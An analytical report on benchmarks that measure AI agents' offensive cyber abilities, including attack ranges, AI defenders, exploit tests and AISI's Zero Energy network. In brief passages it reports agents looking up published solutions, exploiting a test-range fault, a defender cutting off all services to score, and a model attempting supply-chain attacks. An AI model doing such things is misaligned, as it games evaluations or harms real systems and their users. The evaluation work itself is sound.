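An agent may take up to 150 actions on a web application and 500 on a network, and has two hours for either. These limits affect the scores. The applications have about seven flaws on average, which leaves around 20 actions per flaw, and one has 16, which leaves fewer than 10. The time limit probably hurts slow models too. On the networks, GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes per attempt and GLM-5.1 averaged 111, so most of GLM-5.1's attempts must have come close to two hours.

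### What hints reveal about failure

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, using models available in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 in Codex did best, scoring 16.1% on the web applications and 31.7% on the networks, averaged over three attempts. The network percentages match whole numbers out of 41, which is close to the number of machines on planted paths, so GPT-5.5 seems to have reached about 13 of 41 scored targets. The 31.7% is not the share of all 156 machines that it took over.

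The researchers repeated the tests with two levels of hints to find out what was holding the agents back.

| Level | Web applications | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The addresses of the entry machines |
| 1 | Also the pages that contain flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific flaws and weaknesses, such as where to find leaked credentials |

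The next table gives the results for GPT-5.5 and the average of all six systems.

| Level | GPT-5.5, web | Six systems, web | GPT-5.5, networks | Six systems, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 10.4% | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| 1 | 32.1% | 19.3% | 32.5% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 20.4% | 46.3% | 23.0% |

On the web applications, GPT-5.5's score doubled when it knew which pages to attack but hardly changed when it also knew the type of flaw. Many of its failures without hints must therefore have come from never finding the right page. Consistent with this, it found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, such as a login followed by a click, but only 11% of those six away. Even when it knew both the page and the type, GPT-5.5 failed on two thirds of the flaws, so finding the page was not the only difficulty.

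A map of the network made almost no difference, which makes sense because a map doesn't show which machines are worth attacking. An intruder with a map of Alder Freight's forty office computers would still have to discover that the wiki names the backup account. The more specific hints at Level 2 helped a lot, but they combine several kinds of information, so the results don't show whether the agents mainly needed to know where a weakness was or what it was.

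In one attempt without hints, GPT-5.5 broke into an entry machine, found an administrator's credentials in a database and used them to take over a machine in the next section. From there it reached the third section and compromised another machine, but it never found the credentials for the last part of the path. A scaffold designed for security testing may not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues gave the specialised agent PentestGPT-V2 the network tasks that all six systems in their failure analysis had failed, and it failed them too.

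The results for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude 12 network attempts in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons. Its score therefore reflects what it can do when it doesn't refuse, and a user whose requests were repeatedly refused would achieve less with it.

### Which flaws an agent finds twice

The average over three attempts doesn't show how widely they differed. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web flaws at Level 0, but it found 14 of these in only one attempt. The published totals imply that it found another 12 in two attempts and only 5 in all three (14 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 53 successes, or 16.1% of 330 chances).

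The relevant score is 31 of 110 (28.2%) for an attacker who can try three times and needs to find each flaw only once, but 5 of 110 (4.5%) for a company that wants an agent to find the same flaws in every test. On the networks, GPT-5.5's score rises from 31.7% to 43.9% when success in any one of three attempts is enough, and its Level 2 score rises from 46.3% to 68.3%.

The agents got no credit for real flaws they found that were not on the reference list. Some of these flaws were old and already public. Others were zero-days, including one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. GPT-5.5 noticed that a user could make the program write files outside the intended folder, which might allow an attacker to take over the service. The researchers had to confirm such findings by hand. They don't give a total, so it is unclear how much the benchmark understates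 what the agents found.

### Persistent but noisy

Some of the networks have defences. Antivirus software deletes suspicious files, and in selected networks another AI agent defends by reacting to repeated failed logins or obvious scanning. The defences also include honeypots, decoy services that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any contact with one is a warning.

The agents handled the antivirus software better than the honeypots. When the software deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which might have exposed them in a real attack.

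The agents might have worked more quietly if they had been told to avoid detection. Their instructions were to "iterate aggressively", keep moving and use as much of their budget as possible, and they were scored only on the machines they reached. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare the same network with its defences on and off, so their results don't show how many machines the defences protected.

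### Twenty attacks against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) put a defender in every experiment. They mainly wanted to know whether an AI agent could imitate the methods of known hacking groups, so they wrote five versions of the attacker's instructions, each based on a group linked to Russia, China or North Korea. Each version attacked two ranges and faced two defenders, one at a time, on each range, for a total of 20 experiments.

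One range simulates a technology company with about 20 machines. The other is a military exercise with about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and the defender was either the same model or the much smaller alias2-mini. The defender had half an hour to secure the network before the attack, which lasted about five and a half hours.

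Alias Robotics built the agents and alias2-mini, and the company CYBER RANGES provided the networks. Both companies have staff among the researchers, so they were partly evaluating their own products. A language model drafted the account of each experiment from the logs, though a person checked it.

The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled. The undefended sessions come from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which used the same two networks and the same attacking model.

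| Range | Defender | Machines taken over in each session |
|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 6, 11 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6, 3, 4, 2, 8 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 12, 6, 11, 10, 10 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten experiments on the company network as wins for the attacker, and all ten on the military network as successful defences or draws. But in one of the "wins" the attacker took over only two firewalls. That doesn't appear to meet the researchers' own definition of a compromise, which requires control of the central account system or of at least three machines. In one of the "defences" the attacker also took over two machines, after the defender's session had ended. Still, the difference between the two networks is very large.

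### The defender or the network

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout determined who won, because changing the hacking group or the defender didn't change the winner. Their 20 experiments alone can't establish this, since all of them included a defender. The military network might have been easy to attack but also easy to defend.

Even without a defender, the attacker would probably have taken over few machines on the military network in five and a half hours. Its first undefended session there lasted about four hours and gave it only three machines, all of them firewalls, while the session that gave it 11 machines on the company network was about as long. It eventually took over the whole military network, but only after about 48 hours spread over several undefended sessions.

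Some of the defenders also did very little. In one of the military experiments, the defender never noticed the attacker, but the attacker still failed to take over anything. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes an earlier test in which alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed anyway, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

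Layout alone may not explain why the results differed. The military network kept its sections strictly apart, but the company network also had factory passwords on its security tools. In 8 of the 10 company experiments, the attacker took over the software that the defender used to manage the machines. Researchers could find out whether layout or passwords mattered more by changing only the passwords on the company network and running the attacks again.

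The choice of defender did make a difference on the company network. All five versions of the attacker took over more machines against alias2-mini than against Opus 4.6, with an average of 9.8 compared with 4.6. If the two defenders were equally good, all five comparisons would favour Opus 4.6 only about once in 32 times. The results against alias2-mini look much like those with no defender. Balassone and colleagues found that changing the factory passwords before the attack helped most, and that early detection helped surprisingly little. The fastest detection on the company network came after eight minutes, and the attacker in that experiment still went on to take over 12 machines.

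Whether the attacker could get in probably depended mostly on the network. On the weaker network, the defender probably affected how far the attacker got.

### Winning by switching everything off

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also includes a more direct test of defenders on MHBench, an open platform for simulated networks. Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 flags on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one within an hour. One defender on a single machine made little difference on the larger network, where the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags. When a defender had full access to every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

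On the larger network, however, the defenders got this result by blocking all traffic, which made every server unreachable. A score based only on captured flags rewards this defense despite the disruption. At Alder Freight, it would keep the customer database safe, but customers couldn't upload delivery notes and staff couldn't use the file server.

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, avoid this problem with matches where two AI teams attack each other's services and protect their own. A team gets 100 or 200 points for each flag it captures and 13 for each round its service stays up, and loses points when the service fails. Services often failed during the 20-minute matches. Alias Robotics' model alias1 beat GPT-5 on two of ten services, tied on four and lost on four.

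### Why defended ranges are hard to repeat

An active defender tests abilities that a passive network doesn't, because the attacker may have to abandon a password it found an hour earlier or slow down to avoid attention. In one session on the company network, the defender changed the users' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and found the new passwords in its records. It needed more than 12 hours to gain control, compared with about four when there was no defender.

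The same interaction makes the results difficult to reproduce. A language model can act differently each time it runs, so when the defender is also a model, the attacker may face a different network in every attempt. Getting a stable average then requires more attempts, and each takes hours. Defenders also break things. In one session, alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine after four hours, so the attacker had no opponent for the rest of the test. If a company withdraws the defender's model, nobody can run the same test again.

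*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that such ranges will stay difficult because attackers and defenders improve together. But this makes progress harder to track. If attackers win 30% of the time this year and 30% next year, they may not have improved, or both sides may have become much better. Researchers need a fixed defender to measure attackers over time, and the best current defender to estimate how attacks would go today. Running each attacker with and without a defender, and recording whether the company's services kept working, would make either result easier to interpret. Alternatively, Irregular's evasion tasks test stealth separately.

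### The case for and against open ranges

Open ranges let outsiders rerun a test, inspect its verifier and look for mistakes. They also reduce the risk of losing a test, as happened when Hack The Box, a company that runs security exercises, discontinued a platform on which AI attackers and defenders had competed in earlier research. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, nobody can now reproduce the results that depended on it. Liu and colleagues add that risks are harder to spot early if few people have access to realistic ranges.

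CAIBench's ten cyber ranges all come from public collections, so the models may have seen solutions during training. GPT-5 succeeded on 60% of the ranges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and alias1 on 50%, and the older alias0 on 30%. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gave each model one attempt per range, so GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and alias1 amounts to a single range. The ranges are also simpler than the term "cyber range" suggests, since the list of skills they require doesn't include moving from one machine to another, which is central to The Last Ones and AgentCyberRange.

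An agent with internet access may be able to look up a solution that it doesn't remember from training. On one of Hack The Box's networks, an agent captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers discarded the result because the agent had looked up published solutions. They could confirm only 14 flags as its own work. AgentCyberRange's agents also had internet access so that they could install tools, and its full dataset is now public. The 18 zero-days were a good test of discovery while their details were private, but later models may learn about them in training.

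To guard against contamination, researchers could publish the toolchain and some of the networks, and keep other networks of similar difficulty private. CAGE suits this arrangement because it keeps the tasks separate from the software that runs them. If a new model did much better on the public networks than on the private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation.

The risk of misuse is harder to judge. The flaws themselves are of little use to attackers, since most were already public or planted, and the researchers told developers about the zero-days before including them. The larger concern is that people can also use a range with an automatic verifier to train an attacking agent, because the verifier shows what worked after every attempt. A well-funded group could build its own range, so an open one mainly helps people who couldn't, including defenders who can use it to test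 their own tools. The benefits of openness seem greater than this risk for networks whose flaws are mostly known. That could change if someone released a detailed copy of a particular organisation's network, because an attacker could then rehearse on it before attacking the real one.

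## Three test suites for one model

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), from the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on single skills, complete attacks and real products. The models scored nearly the same on two of the three single skills because both were close to the maximum, and they tied on the third. Astra succeeded about twice as often as Sol on complete attacks and also did much better on real products. The table gives the success rates.

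| Suite | Part | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges | Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges | Vulnerability research | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges | Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | All scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber | Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber | Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber | Elite | 0% | 0% |

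### What each suite asks of an agent

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the Atomic Challenges as private, self-contained tests of a single foundational skill. The network tasks include mapping a network and dealing with a firewall. The vulnerability tasks include reverse engineering, searching code for flaws and writing exploits. The evasion tasks test whether an agent can avoid detection by security tools. Mapping Alder Freight's office network would be about the right size for one task.

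CyScenarioBench tests complete attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the benchmark's designers study a real incident and draw an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to an objective and what each step requires. They then build a new network around the tree. An agent can choose the wrong branch and have to recover, whereas The Last Ones follows one planted path. The environments include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees, some of whom are easier to fool than others. Some scenarios require the agent to pick out a password from a recorded meeting. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination, and it acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces the people and defences of a real company.

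FrontierCyber replaces the simulation with real software and hardware, including phones, databases and web browsers. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the agent where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the objective and the agent's starting position, which includes its tools, access and budget. For example, the agent might control a phone app with no special permissions and have to obtain a file from the phone's Downloads folder. The verifier checks for a hidden string that the agent can get only by reaching the objective.

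Irregular's *FrontierCyber* also describes a way to detect partial progress. The designers install an app with an unusual name on a phone and give the agent access only through the browser, which should not reveal what else is installed. If the agent mentions the app's name in its reasoning, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

Astra's successes included an exploit for the latest release of a widely used database system and a way for a phone app to change text messages it was only allowed to read. Astra also took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised program. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

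Some FrontierCyber challenges use old software with known flaws, so the total score combines discovery with the exploitation of known flaws. Challenges that use current software can also end up testing both. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an earlier attempt that began 55 minutes after developers had added a fix to a program's public code, but before they had released the fixed version. Sol noticed the change, worked out its purpose and solved the challenge about five hours after the fix appeared. Sol had not discovered the flaw, but the attempt showed how quickly an attacker could exploit one that developers had just fixed.

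### What a score near the ceiling hides

Irregular's network tasks alone would have shown almost no difference between Sol and Astra, even though one completed scenarios twice as often as the other.

The CyScenarioBench scenarios must include harder steps than the Atomic tasks, or demand something that the tasks leave out. By the earlier formula for a chain of steps, Astra's 100% success rate at each step means it should have completed every scenario, but it failed in 41% of its attempts. The formula does happen to give Sol's score of 27% for a chain of 21 steps with a 94% chance of success at each. The tasks may leave out consistent reasoning over a long period and quick decisions, since Irregular's earlier report found that Sol did worse when it needed either.

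Better evasion probably doesn't explain Astra's gain on the scenarios, because its evasion score hardly changed. But the score is an average, so the set of evasion tasks it could solve may still have changed. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic tasks at least once. It never failed a network or vulnerability task, so the two it never solved must have tested evasion. Sol had solved all 22 at least once in the earlier test. If the tasks were the same, Astra consistently failed two that Sol could sometimes solve.

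OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, while Sol completed 6. On the scenarios each model completed at least once, Astra's average success rate was about 66% and Sol's was about 45%. Irregular estimated that a success on its suites cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token for both.

On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra scored 100% on the vulnerability tasks, but on FrontierCyber's real products it failed 61% of the Hard challenges. One reason may be that some of these challenges have no solution, since Irregular doesn't plant flaws in the products.

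The 86 successes may also involve fewer than 86 different flaws. Irregular combines the same kinds of system with different objectives, so exploiting one serious flaw in a phone or database might solve several challenges.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, calling public cybersecurity benchmarks "useless". His company's agents surpassed all of them within four weeks. But Irregular points out that an easy suite is still useful for comparing smaller models and checking whether a new version has lost an ability. The Atomic Challenges can still serve those purposes, and their evasion tasks are far from saturated.

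### When Hard is no harder than Easy

Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges but only 14% of the Easy ones. Irregular assigns these labels before any model attempts the challenges. It doesn't know a solution, so it bases the labels on the programming language, how much scrutiny the code has already had, the probable number of steps and the strength of the defences.

The published figures suggest that Sol's odd result depends on about one challenge. If each percentage is the share of challenges solved, and the 226 challenges include the seven that OpenAI says are Elite, then the Easy group must have had 35, 43 or 49 challenges to fit all the percentages and totals. Sol would have solved 5, 6 or 7 of them, respectively. One more success would have raised its Easy score to 16% or 17%. Sol's higher score on the Hard challenges is therefore no evidence that they were easier.

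It is still surprising that Sol didn't do much better on the Easy challenges. Astra did, scoring 63% on Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, so the challenges labeled Easy were easier for the stronger model. Sol may have lacked an ability that most of the challenges require, in which case its few successes would have depended more on the quirks of particular systems than on their general difficulty. The labels did not separate Medium from Hard for either model, but with groups of this size, Astra's nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

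Experts may also misjudge which tasks are hard for a model. They might rate a famous program as difficult because people have already found its obvious flaws, but a model may do better on it because the program is widely discussed in its training data. An obscure device might seem easy to an expert but appear rarely in that data. Irregular accepts that individual difficulty labels can be wrong and checks them afterwards against the models' actual results. It recommends judging a model across the whole suite.

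The seven Elite challenges are too few to show much. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 13% of the time.

The labels can also go out of date, because developers fix flaws and attackers publish new methods. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of FrontierCyber and at the same time. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in its earlier test and 15% in the later comparison. Comparing that 10% with Astra's 38% would exaggerate the improvement. Sol's scores on the Atomic Challenges fell between the two tests, from 98% to 94% on network attack, from 91% to 85% on vulnerability research and from 56% to 51% on evasion. Astra's six-point lead on the network tasks is only slightly larger than the four-point difference between Sol's two scores on them.

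### What 100% on ExploitBench means

OpenAI's own tests concentrated on exploits. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested whether agents could turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working exploits. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the developers' fix, so it doesn't have to discover anything. The benchmark divides progress into 16 capabilities in five tiers:

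| Tier | What the agent has shown |
|---|---|
| 5 | Its input runs the code that the fix changed |
| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw |
| 3 | It has some control over memory inside V8's sandbox |
| 2 | It can get at memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 | It can redirect the program or run code of its own |

The verifier changes its secret values each time, so an agent can't pass by repeating an answer from an earlier attempt.

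In the first results, from May 2026, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws in the standard set-up but never managed to run its own code. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 37 and ran its own code on 18.

OpenAI later reported 78.5% for Sol and 100% for Astra. It gave each model five attempts at each flaw. A model got full credit for a flaw if any attempt ended with the model running its own code. Otherwise, its score for that flaw was the share of the 16 capabilities it had shown across its attempts. Sol's 78.5% is the average of these scores, so it doesn't mean Sol fully exploited 78.5% of the flaws. A model that showed 12 of the 16 capabilities on every flaw and never ran its own code would score 75%.

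Astra's 100% means that it ran its own code at least once in each of the 41 tasks, but the score is a poor measure of reliability. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The public leaderboard, from which Epoch AI takes its figures, averages over attempts instead, so its scores are not comparable with OpenAI's.

Contamination may also have raised the score. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the flaws were already public, although some had no published exploit or bug report. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw. It then recalled a different V8 flaw and used it to run its own code, which takes skill but isn't what the task was meant to measure.

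OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI says that the benchmark's 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% with fewer limits. Astra's score was about seven times Sol's first score and more than three times its second. Both ratios are much larger than on the original benchmark, where Astra was already at the ceiling.

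The fall from 100% to 39.0% does not measure contamination, because the two tests differ in other ways. The newer one gives credit only when the agent runs its own code, which some of its flaws may not allow. Its scores also seem to be averages over several attempts, since a single attempt at each of the 20 flaws would give a multiple of 5%, not 39.0% or 5.5%. Nor was the test limited to known flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

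Astra also fell well short of a perfect score on other exploit tests. On ExploitGym, it scored only 42.4%, up from Sol's 30.3%. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress and has an AI judge check that the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI also tested both models on 22 targets inspired by the software it uses to run and contain programs internally. Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

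### Hardened targets and who tests them

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the abilities it observed fell short of successfully attacking fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts, however, reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The experts supervised Astra for safety but did not suggest where to look. These break-ins contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate the model's cyber abilities as Critical.

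Both findings can be true because the tests gave Astra different targets and resources. OpenAI let it use the web, the targets' source code and up to 64 subagents, additional agents that work on parts of a task. Irregular gave it no access to the public internet. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, rightly warns against treating the two sets of results as one. Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests prove that it can defeat some hardened targets, but they don't show how often it would. Its failures in Irregular's tests apply only to those targets and limits, and two OpenAI models have since completed a hardened range.

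It can also be difficult to tell whether a target is hardened. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that release.

Irregular has a commercial interest in this work. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it to test their models. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million in funding and millions in annual revenue, and says that the company also builds defences for AI systems. Irregular might be reluctant to embarrass a client, but it also benefits if customers think that AI attacks are a serious danger. These incentives don't mean that the results are wrong, and Irregular did publish findings that a client might not have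 wanted to advertise, including that Sol did not improve on GPT-5.5 on the most severe flaws.

A larger problem is that the suites are private. Irregular could give independent researchers access under a confidentiality agreement, or publish scenarios it no longer uses.

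## A hardened network with no planted path

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with strong security controls and no planted path. In AISI's first results, published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every run they completed. This is strong evidence that an AI agent can find its own route through a defended network. But a fault in the range and several missing protections made the task easier than attacking a fully protected company.

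### How AISI built Zero Energy

The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

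The company has three Active Directory forests, one each for its corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing a company's accounts and machines, and a forest is a self-contained directory of them. An intruder who takes over one forest does not automatically control the others.

Several other protections would hinder someone trying the Alder Freight attack on this network. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, so their passwords are less likely to turn up on an ordinary office computer. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes messages harder to forge or read. It also has single sign-on (one login for several services) and endpoint protection (security software on individual machines). AISI had described its earlier ranges as having no defensive tools.

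The agent starts on a machine connected to the network but has no account on the company's systems. It has to gain control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by producing the password hash of the domain's main administrator account, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI gave the agents this objective without hints and ran the tests offline. AISI also monitored the agents separately to keep them within the limits of the test.

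### What the models achieved

The table gives the results, with costs at OpenAI's public prices.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving it out is reasonable, since the agent did not cause the problem. Such exclusions can make a model look slightly better than it is, because runs that are going badly last longer and so are more likely to be interrupted, but one run makes little difference here.

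GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines gave the five-hour figure, but a typical run took about three times as long. Dividing cost by time gives roughly $10 an hour for the fastest run and for both models' medians, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than its predecessor mainly because it finished sooner.

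GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. If GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost about the same, its median run used close to 190 million, nearly twice the 100 million limit AISI had set on The Last Ones. On that rough estimate, GPT-6 Astra would have failed most of its runs under that limit, and Zero Energy would have looked much more secure.

Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would complete the range, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did. AISI's staff had planned to use the range for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra instead solved it in all twelve runs between 10 and 13 November. If the average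 cost was close to the median, those runs cost about $2,000 in tokens, whereas the range took five months of expert work to build.

Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the strongest models, but time and cost still do. Both depend partly on how fast OpenAI runs its models and how much it charges per token, so the number of tokens in a successful run would be a fairer measure for comparing the efficiency of two OpenAI models.

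The results don't rank OpenAI's models against those of other companies either. Infosecurity Magazine compares results from different ranges when it concludes that the Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. Mythos Preview's results came from The Last Ones in April. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which will allow a direct comparison.

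### Why the agent has to do research

On The Last Ones, the designers planted every weakness the agent needs to find and connect. On Zero Energy, they tried to leave no complete route, so an agent has to discover a weakness that nobody has pointed out, as in a vulnerability-discovery benchmark, and use it in the same attempt to get through a network, as on a range. The agent doesn't know in advance whether a discovery will help it get further.

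Suppose Alder Freight hires a consultant who fixes the delivery-note reader, deletes the password from the settings file and limits what the backup account can open. An intruder could no longer follow the old chain and would have to study how the remaining services work, guess where two of them might interact insecurely, and test the guess. Most guesses would be wrong, and a correct one might give access to a useless machine.

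The Astra models worked in a similar way. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned on different systems. They built or repaired their own tools and used knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges and suggests that the models may be better than previous ones at solving problems on their own.

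Part of the change may come from the range. An agent that can follow a planted path has little reason to experiment, so the earlier ranges gave models few chances to show that they could. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are evidence that the models also differ. AISI could learn more by comparing the records of the runs, which might show whether Sol formed similar hypotheses but tested them badly, or never formed any.

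A route that nobody planted might consist of settings and permissions that are each harmless but dangerous in combination, without any flaw in a commercial product. The five steps that a model chained together on AISI's own research platform were of this kind, and the new techniques that Help Net Security describes could be too. This matters to defenders because a software company can fix a flaw in its product for every customer, but each organisation has to correct its own settings.

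The absence of a planted path also changes the scoring. Any route to the password hash counts, so an agent can't lose credit for finding a weakness the designers hadn't listed, as agents did on AgentCyberRange. But with no predetermined steps to count, an agent that stops just short of the objective gets the same score as one that achieves nothing. Designers could award partial credit for results that most routes would include, such as obtaining a first account or taking over one of the three forests, though an unexpected route might bypass some of these.

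### How to show that there is a way through

Zero Energy had no planted path to prove that it could be solved. According to Diario TI, which relies on a summary by the website Madrobot, the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective.

If every model had failed, AISI would have had trouble telling whether the network was secure against any attacker starting from that position, the models lacked the necessary skill, or they needed more tokens. Irregular has the same difficulty with its FrontierCyber challenges, some of which may have no solution. A run of failures on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, no matter how often researchers repeat the test.

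A single success removes most of this uncertainty because it shows that a route exists. It also makes other models' failures more informative. Once the Astra models had broken the network, AISI could attribute Sol's failures to the model itself, provided that Sol had faced the same version of the network with enough tokens to finish.

Designers who want to know that a route exists before they test any models could hire human experts to attack the range. If the experts succeed, they prove that there is a route and provide a human time to compare with the models', like AISI's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones. If they fail, the designers still don't know whether a route exists, but they do know that the range is difficult for people.

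Evaluators can also test the agent on a copy of the range with one known weakness put back. An agent that completes the copy but not the original can evidently carry out the rest of the attack, so it fails on the original because that weakness is missing. An agent that also fails on the copy has a more basic problem. This control needs only some extra runs and narrows down why an agent failed, but it doesn't prove that the original is solvable.

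Reviewing the design is a weaker check. Reviewers can remove obvious routes, but they rely on their own idea of how an attack might proceed. If Diario TI's account is right, the models found at least one route that the NCSC's specialists had missed. The models may also have used faults that appeared only when AISI built the network.

Solving one version of a range doesn't prove that later versions are solvable. Mathur reports that AISI intends to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version of Zero Energy. This may close the routes that the Astra models used. AISI could replay those routes on the new version before testing any models. If one still works, the new version is solvable, and later failures will be easy to interpret. If none works, AISI will again not know whether the range can be solved.

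### A fault in the range

AISI intended the agents to break into the company's external machines before they could reach anything behind them. But it had misconfigured the range's router, and the agents could make their connections appear to come from inside the range. This gave them access to protected internal services and to the domain controllers, the servers that manage the company's accounts, though they still had no login credentials. AISI says the agents therefore started "from a position of assumed compromise", meaning the test treated the intruder as already inside. Diario TI reports that AISI's review of the range had missed the error.

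The runs thus tested roughly the same part of an attack as The Last Ones, which also begins after initial access. The results suggest that an agent already inside has a high chance of finishing, but they can't be used to estimate its chance of getting past the external machines. As on Cooling Tower, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of these two chances. If GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the external machines only half the time, it would complete the intended attack in about half of its runs.

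Even this calculation assumes that the agents would have reached the same position by the intended route. Control of an external machine might have given them less access to the internal network than the router did, though it might also have given them useful information, such as passwords stored on that machine. AISI has to correct the router and run the models again to find out.

Repeating the test can't reveal or correct an error of this kind, because all 23 successful runs used the same network with the same way in. The number of successes, across two models, only makes luck a very poor explanation.

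Such an error is particularly awkward on a range with no planted path. Designers who planned a route can recognise a shortcut, but every route through Zero Energy is unplanned, so its designers can't use their intentions to tell a discovery from an accident. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and someone could argue that the agents found exactly the kind of mistake the range was meant to test.

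A better criterion is whether the fault belongs to the simulated company or to the equipment that runs the simulation. If an employee of the company could plausibly have made the mistake, an agent that exploits it has shown a relevant skill. Exploiting a mistake in how AISI connected its test machine to the virtual network is much weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. AISI plans to remove the router error, so it evidently regards the error as a fault in the test.

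Designers can look for these faults by checking whether the agent's starting machine can reach services it shouldn't. An ordinary connection test would probably have missed this one, because the agents had to disguise where their traffic came from. The designers would need to test the boundary as an attacker would, or search the records of early runs for anything they had believed impossible.

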